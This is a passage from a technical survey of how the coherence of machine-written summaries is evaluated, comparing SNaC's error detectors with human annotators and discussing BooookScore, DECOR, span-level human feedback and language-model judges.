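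|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharE | .79 (.86) | .81 | .80 | .88 | .71 | .79 |
| SceneE | .35 (.58) | .49 | .40 | .58 | .36 | .44 |
| RefE | .19 (.44) | .22 | .21 | .31 | .17 | .22 |
| InconE | .25 (.25) | .02 | .04 | .29 | .16 | .20 |

The detector has higher recall than the person for every error type except InconE, partly because it was trained on the pooled marks of three people. It was therefore trained to flag anything that any of the three would have marked, while the person marks only what they notice themselves.

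Suppose a text has 100 errors, and each annotator independently finds 40 of them and marks nothing else. Two annotators would together find 64, and these form the answer key. The third would find about 26 of those 64, a recall of 0.4. A detector that reproduced the pooled marks of all three would flag 78 errors, including all 64 in the key, for a recall of 1.

The altered key also lowers the detector's precision. In the example, 14 of the detector's 78 marks would count as wrong because only the third annotator had made them, so its precision would be 0.82 even though every mark was correct. In the actual results, precision for SceneE falls from 0.58 to 0.35 when one annotator's marks are removed from the key.

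Goyal and colleagues call this unfair to the detector, but the key is also unfair to the person. In the example, the key omits 14 of the third annotator's 40 marks, so an annotator who made no mistakes gets a precision of only 0.64. No bracketed figure corrects for this, because a key with all three annotators' marks would include the person's own. The detector's .86 for CharE is therefore not comparable with the person's .88.

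The detector marks more passages than a person does, so it finds more of the errors in the answer key, which is made up of other people's marks, but it also makes more marks that are not in the key. Finding more errors therefore doesn't show that it has better judgment than a person. Their F1 scores for CharE, SceneE and RefE are close, and the person scores slightly higher on two of the three. Because the key comes from readers, the test can only measure how well the detector predicts what readers will object to.

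Comparing the detector with a human reader helps explain its low scores. On RefE, a person does about as badly as the detector (.22 against .21), so much of the problem is that readers disagree about what needs explaining. The detector is clearly worse than a person at finding contradictions (InconE), scoring .04 against the person's .20, which is also low.

### Uses for located errors

Goyal and colleagues suggested that a system could use the located errors to correct a summary after a model has written it, but they did not build one. Such a system would also need information from the book, because a CharE mark on "Lord Findon" shows where an introduction is missing but not who he is. A model that saw only the summary might wrongly add that he is Fenwick's uncle, which would make the summary easy to follow but false.

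Two later projects located errors in text and used them to improve it, though neither builds on SNaC. *DECOR* (Zhang, Diaz and colleagues, 2024) uses essays by people learning English and follows the sentence-by-sentence procedure of Maimon and Tsarfaty's COHESENTIA. After a program had corrected the grammar of 100 essays, two experienced English teachers judged whether each of the 1,352 sentences was coherent with everything before it. For each of the 446 they found incoherent, they chose reasons from a list and either rewrote the sentence with as few changes as possible or deleted it. The reasons include a reference to something the essay hasn't introduced, a contradiction, and a remark that strays from the topic.

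Zhang and colleagues' best detector reached a weighted F1 of 68.5%. This measure averages the F1 for coherent and incoherent sentences, weighted by how common each is, so calling every sentence coherent would score about 54%. The detector was trained on other student essays that GPT-4 had labeled. The same model scored only 62.2% when trained on COHESENTIA's human-labeled stories, although there were fewer of them. This suggests that training on text similar to the test text can matter more than having people label it, which makes it harder to attribute the advantage of SNaC's detectors to human annotations alone.

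Zhang and colleagues then trained language models to rewrite the incoherent sentences, with or without being told why they were incoherent. GPT-4 judged 77.5% of the best model's rewrites acceptable when the model had the reasons and 75.1% when it did not, a difference of five of the 213 test sentences. Better evidence comes from a comparison of 100 rewrites by a smaller model with GPT-4's own, though the only judge was one of the paper's authors. The smaller model won more often and lost much less often when it had the reasons, and the difference was statistically significant.

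The other project used marked spans to train the model that writes the text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people read a language model's long answers to questions about documents. The readers highlighted what they liked and disliked, for any reason, and said why. The model then rewrote its answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite gave a before-and-after pair, and training taught the model to prefer the later answer. The 277 marked answers produced 1,303 pairs.

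The usual method is to show people two whole answers and ask which is better. CH-Wang and colleagues compared a model trained on these rankings with one trained on marked spans. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Based on human judges' choices, the span-trained model scored 1634 and the ranking-trained model 1465. This gap of 169 points predicts that the span-trained model wins about 73% of comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Marking the spans and reasons as well as ranking the answers took 9% longer than ranking alone.

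Rewriting in small steps was not essential. Training on just the original and the fully rewritten answer scored 1612, which was not statistically significantly different from 1634. CH-Wang and colleagues also did not test having the model choose the spans itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the human marks and how much from having the model revise its answers. The readers almost never agreed on exact spans. Like Goyal and colleagues, CH-Wang and colleagues kept marks that only one person had made, reasoning that other readers might well have endorsed them if asked.

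## Prompted language models as judges of coherence

Training SNaC's detectors took thousands of hand-marked sentences, all from three summarizers that newer models soon replaced. A large language model can instead mark errors by following written instructions and a few examples. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to do this for summaries of whole books. Goyal also led the work on SNaC, and both methods look for places that would confuse someone who has only the summary.

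GPT-4 also wrote the summaries. It could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, so Chang and colleagues had it summarize each book in chunks, using two methods. The first, hierarchical merging, is much like Wu and colleagues' method of summarizing chunks and joining the results, but without special training. In the second, incremental updating, GPT-4 goes through the chunks in order and revises a single running summary after each one, shortening it when it grows too long.

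### New books and open questions

BookSum, the usual collection for this task, consists of famous novels and summaries from study-guide websites. Both are in the training data of large language models, and GPT-4 could complete several of the BookSum summaries from their opening words. A model that has memorized a study guide can write a coherent summary without piecing one together from chunks of the book. Chang and colleagues therefore bought 100 books published within the previous year. They found reviews of these books online but no summaries.

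Memorization is still a problem with newer models. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) had models describe films from their subtitles, then gave five of the models only the titles and years of 50 films. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well with these as with the complete subtitles.

Four professional proofreaders each read the GPT-4 summaries of 25 of the books. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, without choosing from a list of error types. This produced 1,193 marks, 840 in the incremental summaries and 353 in the merged ones.

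The same four people then checked books they had not annotated and accepted 79.7% of the marks. The standard was lenient, because checkers accepted a mark if they found the words confusing, even if the summary answered the question elsewhere. Agreeing with a question someone has already asked is also easier than thinking of it unprompted. The 79.7% is therefore compatible with the low agreement in SNaC, where annotators had to find the errors independently.

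### Eight types of error

Chang and colleagues sorted the marks into eight types. They chose not to use SNaC's list because they considered it too closely tied to older summarizers. The rates below are errors per 100 sentences.

| Type | Example of a reader's question | Closest SNaC type | Incremental | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | Who is this mysterious man? | CharE, RefE | 7.3 | 3.7 |
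| Event omission | What happened to Caeli? | RefE | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | Why would Callista know about the investigation? | None | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | Why the shift to Thea's perspective? | SceneE | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | Why does the same information appear twice? | RepE | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | Why does this chase matter? | None | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | How can a mother and son marry? | InconE | 1.0 | 1.0 |
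| Language | Why "despite", when her love is the reason? | GramE, CorefE | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The overlap gives SNaC's error types only limited independent support, because Goyal worked on both lists. Missing explanations are the main problem in both. The three kinds of omission make up about 65% of the errors in the incremental summaries and 57% in the merged ones.

The causal omission label is new, but SNaC's annotators sometimes marked such gaps as RefE, as with Gabriel's reputation as a shepherd. Salience errors, which are details that don't matter to the plot, correspond to Reinhart's third condition, relevance. SNaC covered relevance only through abrupt changes of scene.

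Grammar and wording errors have become a minor problem, at 4% to 6% of the errors, but repetition, which SNaC also classed as a language error, still accounts for nearly a tenth.

### How the score works

To compute a BooookScore, a program goes through a summary one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it gives GPT-4 a prompt with the definitions of the eight types, two example summaries with 42 marked sentences, the whole summary under test and the sentence to judge. GPT-4 replies either "no confusion" or with questions and error types. For a summary $S$ of $n$ sentences, the score is

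$$\text{BooookScore}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the reply for sentence $i$ is "no confusion" and 0 otherwise. Chang and colleagues report it as a percentage.

Three of the example sentences in the prompt come from a summary of Justin Cronin's novel *The Ferryman*:

| Sentence, partly paraphrased | Answer | $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proctor Bennett, a ferryman in Prospera, helps retiring people move on to new lives. | Where or what is Prospera? (entity omission) | 0 |
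| "Struggling with dreams and discontent, his wife Elise suggests a change in his work." | No confusion | 1 |
| Having decided to stop being a ferryman, Proctor teaches Caeli to swim. | What does quitting have to do with swimming lessons? (discontinuity, causal omission) | 0 |

If these sentences were the whole summary, it would score 1/3, or 33%. The third sentence has two types of error but counts only once. The second passes even though its grammar makes Elise the one who is struggling, when the writer probably meant Proctor. GPT-4 is instructed to report only confusion that would seriously hinder a reader and that nothing in the summary resolves.

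BooookScore differs from SNaC in that last condition, because SNaC's annotators and detectors judge a sentence only against the text before it. If a summary mentions Lord Findon in its fifth sentence and explains who he is in its twentieth, the fifth sentence contains a CharE under SNaC but may not count as an error under BooookScore.

Judging one sentence at a time is slow, and it cost Chang and colleagues about $3 to $8 per summary, compared with $15 for a human annotator. They also tried having GPT-4 annotate a whole summary at once, but it generated too many trivial questions and its annotations agreed poorly with people's.

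### How reliable GPT-4's marks are

The proofreaders also checked GPT-4's marks, mixed with the human ones so that they could not tell which were which. They accepted 78.2% of GPT-4's marks, close to the 79.7% they accepted of the human marks.

This is a measure of precision. Chang and colleagues did not measure recall, because that would have required several people to annotate each summary. Recall matters because every error GPT-4 misses raises the score. A judge that flagged only the sentence with the most obvious error in each summary would have high precision but would rate almost everything as coherent.

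GPT-4's marks give the incremental summaries an average score of 82.4 and the merged ones 90.8. The proofreaders' marks give 82.1 and 89.4, so GPT-4 flagged about as many sentences as a single person did. This is only indirect evidence that GPT-4 can judge coherence, because it may have flagged different sentences. SNaC also found that one person misses many errors, so the true scores are probably lower than both GPT-4's and the proofreaders'. GPT-4 labeled more errors as omissions than the proofreaders did, and fewer as repetition or language errors, so its counts by type are less trustworthy than its total.

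GPT-4 was judging its own summaries here, which could have inflated the scores. Any such bias seems small, since in a later comparison with smaller chunks it gave the merged summaries by Anthropic's Claude 2 a score of 91.1 and its own 89.1. The two-point gap could be chance, because Chang and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of an average score at 1.5 points.

Chang and colleagues found that merging summaries of separate chunks caused fewer errors of every type except contradictions than updating a running summary, perhaps because updating requires more complicated instructions. They had thought merging might cause more errors, since the model summarizes late chapters without knowing the early ones. With incremental updating, Claude 2 scored 78.6 when the chunks were 2,048 tokens long and 90.9 when they were 88,000 tokens long, which required far fewer updates.

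These scores are from 2023 and are weak evidence of which models are best now. They also measure only coherence. In a summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari, an error no one can detect without the book. GPT-4 gave his parentage correctly in one place and wrongly in another, so a judge with only the summary could at least notice the contradiction. With the large chunks, Claude 2 also left out the story of the family's entire first generation. Leaving a story out completely does not confuse readers, so a summary that covers only part of the book can still get a high BooookScore.

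### Fewer errors than in SNaC

The rates in the table of error types add up to about 22 errors per 100 sentences for the incremental summaries and 13 for the merged ones. SNaC found roughly 30 errors in a summary of 35 to 40 sentences, or about 75 to 85 per 100. Much of GPT-4's apparent four- to sixfold advantage over the earlier summarizers comes from the fact that SNaC pooled three people's marks, while only one person read each GPT-4 summary.

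A fairer comparison counts one annotator's marks, including language errors. That gives about 20 marks per summary in SNaC and 8.4 in GPT-4's incremental summaries, whose error rate implies a length similar to SNaC's, about 38 sentences. The merged summaries had 3.5 marks each but were shorter, at about 28 sentences.

Even this comparison is only approximate. SNaC's annotators had a list of errors to look for, which may have led them to mark more, while the proofreaders marked only what confused them. The two sets of summaries covered different books, and some of SNaC's were of films. SNaC's book summaries were also an intermediate product that no model had merged into a single text. GPT-4's summaries were very likely more coherent, but it's impossible to tell from the data by how much.

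Like SNaC, the study by Chang and colleagues has no marked human-written summaries for comparison. They do discuss one human summary, of a science-fiction story, which they found less clear than GPT-4's. One of its problems is a confusing reference to a "Male Desuffrage Act". This is only one example, but people evidently make this kind of error too.

### Whether to use a single score

Goyal worked on both SNaC and BooookScore, but the two papers take opposite positions on reducing coherence to one number. Goyal and colleagues declined to offer a ready-made score with SNaC because the severity of an error depends on what the summary is for. They also advised against labeling whole sentences, since nobody can tell from such labels what to fix. BooookScore is an average of such labels, although anyone revising the summary can still use GPT-4's questions.

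Chang and colleagues agree that severity is subjective, but see this as a reason to count all errors equally. Some schemes for grading translations give serious errors more weight, but they considered such weights poorly defined for the errors modern models make, since readers disagree about which ones are critical. A single score also let them compare 11 combinations of model, method and chunk size, which they could not have afforded to do with human annotators.

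Counting errors equally treats them as equally severe. Suppose one 40-sentence summary of a detective novel fails to explain four minor place names, while another contradicts itself once about who the murderer is. The first scores 90 and the second 97.5, but the second would probably confuse most readers more.

Counting faulty sentences has one advantage over counting errors, because SNaC's crowdworkers agreed far better on whether a sentence was faulty than on most types of error within it. However, the score then depends on where sentences end, so splitting a long, clear sentence in two raises it. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of contradictions in long stories written by language models, instead counts errors per 10,000 words. It also ranks the models separately for each story, because some prompts lead every model to make more errors.

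Chang and colleagues also asked the proofreaders to compare the two GPT-4 summaries of each book:

| Question | Preferred incremental | Preferred merged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Structure | 35 | 59 | 6 |
| Logic | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Overall | 44 | 54 | 2 |

The BooookScore paper concludes that readers' preferences do not correlate with its score. The overall result, 54 to 44, could easily be chance. But readers preferred the structure of the merged summaries, which have the higher score, and some chose the incremental ones overall because they valued detail more than coherence. The lack of correlation is therefore more of a problem for using BooookScore to measure overall quality than for using it to measure coherence.

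The practical argument for a coherence score is that researchers want a number and will otherwise use one that does not measure coherence. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) presents its summarizer as improving coherence, but its main results are for length control and BERTScore, and BERTScore did not fall for shuffled summaries in SNaC's tests.

### Can newer models judge coherence?

A more basic doubt is whether language models recognize incoherence at all when asked about it. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* with 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment. The stories in each pair are almost identical, but in one an early passage conflicts with a later sentence. For example, Mary is a vegetarian but later orders a cheeseburger.

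They tested six open models in two ways. First, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a story was coherent. They did this at the end of the critical sentence and again at the end of the story. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Second, they asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7.

| Model | Probe at the sentence | Probe at the end | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
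|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

The probes distinguish the stories well at the critical sentence, but four of the six models rate the stories less than one point apart. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer. De Langis and colleagues say this did not substantially improve the ratings, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen3's gap of 1.17, the second largest. However, Qwen3's reasoning contained false alarms, such as calling it odd that a character exercises before and after his walks.

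All six models also gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it conflicted with the earlier passage. GPT-2's probabilities did poorly at detecting coherence errors in SNaC, but here the same sentence appears in both stories, so rare words and names affect both equally. A detector working on a real summary has no coherent version to compare it with.

The probes may be detecting surprise instead of incoherence, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge, and a good story can be surprising. The probes also had labeled examples and the location of the conflict, while the models answering the rating question had neither. Still, the weaker results at the end of the story are a reason to ask a model about each sentence, as BooookScore does, instead of asking for one rating. The study did not test sentence-by-sentence questions. Its largest model has 72 billion parameters, so the results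 may not hold for the strongest models.

The models also reacted more strongly when an event did not suit its setting, such as someone wearing faded jeans to a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait. Human reading times showed no such difference. Models may therefore rely on general knowledge, which is little help with the many contradictions in summaries of fiction that involve facts only the story establishes.

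Better instructions seem to help a little. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had models look for false statements in summaries of 192 conversations between people and AI assistants. The models could see the conversations, so this tests factual consistency rather than coherence, but it measures how much detailed error definitions help, which Chang and colleagues had observed only informally. Results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences a model flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

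With a basic definition of a false statement, GPT-5 reached 58.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 58.4%. With definitions of each specific error, GPT-5 reached 60.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.5%. Performance varied much more between errors than between prompts. GPT-5 reached 87% at detecting when a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact, but only 59% at detecting a changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that their annotators were stricter than the models about small changes of meaning. If so, some apparent mistakes are disagreements about how strict to be, as with RefE in SNaC.

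Nayeem and colleagues provide related evidence for summaries by 2026 models. Nine models, some of them older or small, wrote film synopses of 180 to 300 words, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared these with reference synopses and labeled the errors. It found a missing major event in 79.7% of the synopses, an invented event in 71.1%, weak links between cause and effect in 31.8%, missing motivation in 24.6% and events in the wrong order in 10.4%. The best model on this task, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 3.40 out of 5.

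Most of these labels concern coverage and factual consistency. Weak causality and missing motivation resemble BooookScore's causal omissions, but Luna judged them against a reference, not by whether a reader could follow the synopsis. Luna also did not have the subtitles, so it may have labeled a real event as invented because the reference left it out. Claude Sonnet 5's synopsis scores were within one point of Luna's in 98.2% of cases, but Nayeem and colleagues did not have people check the error labels.
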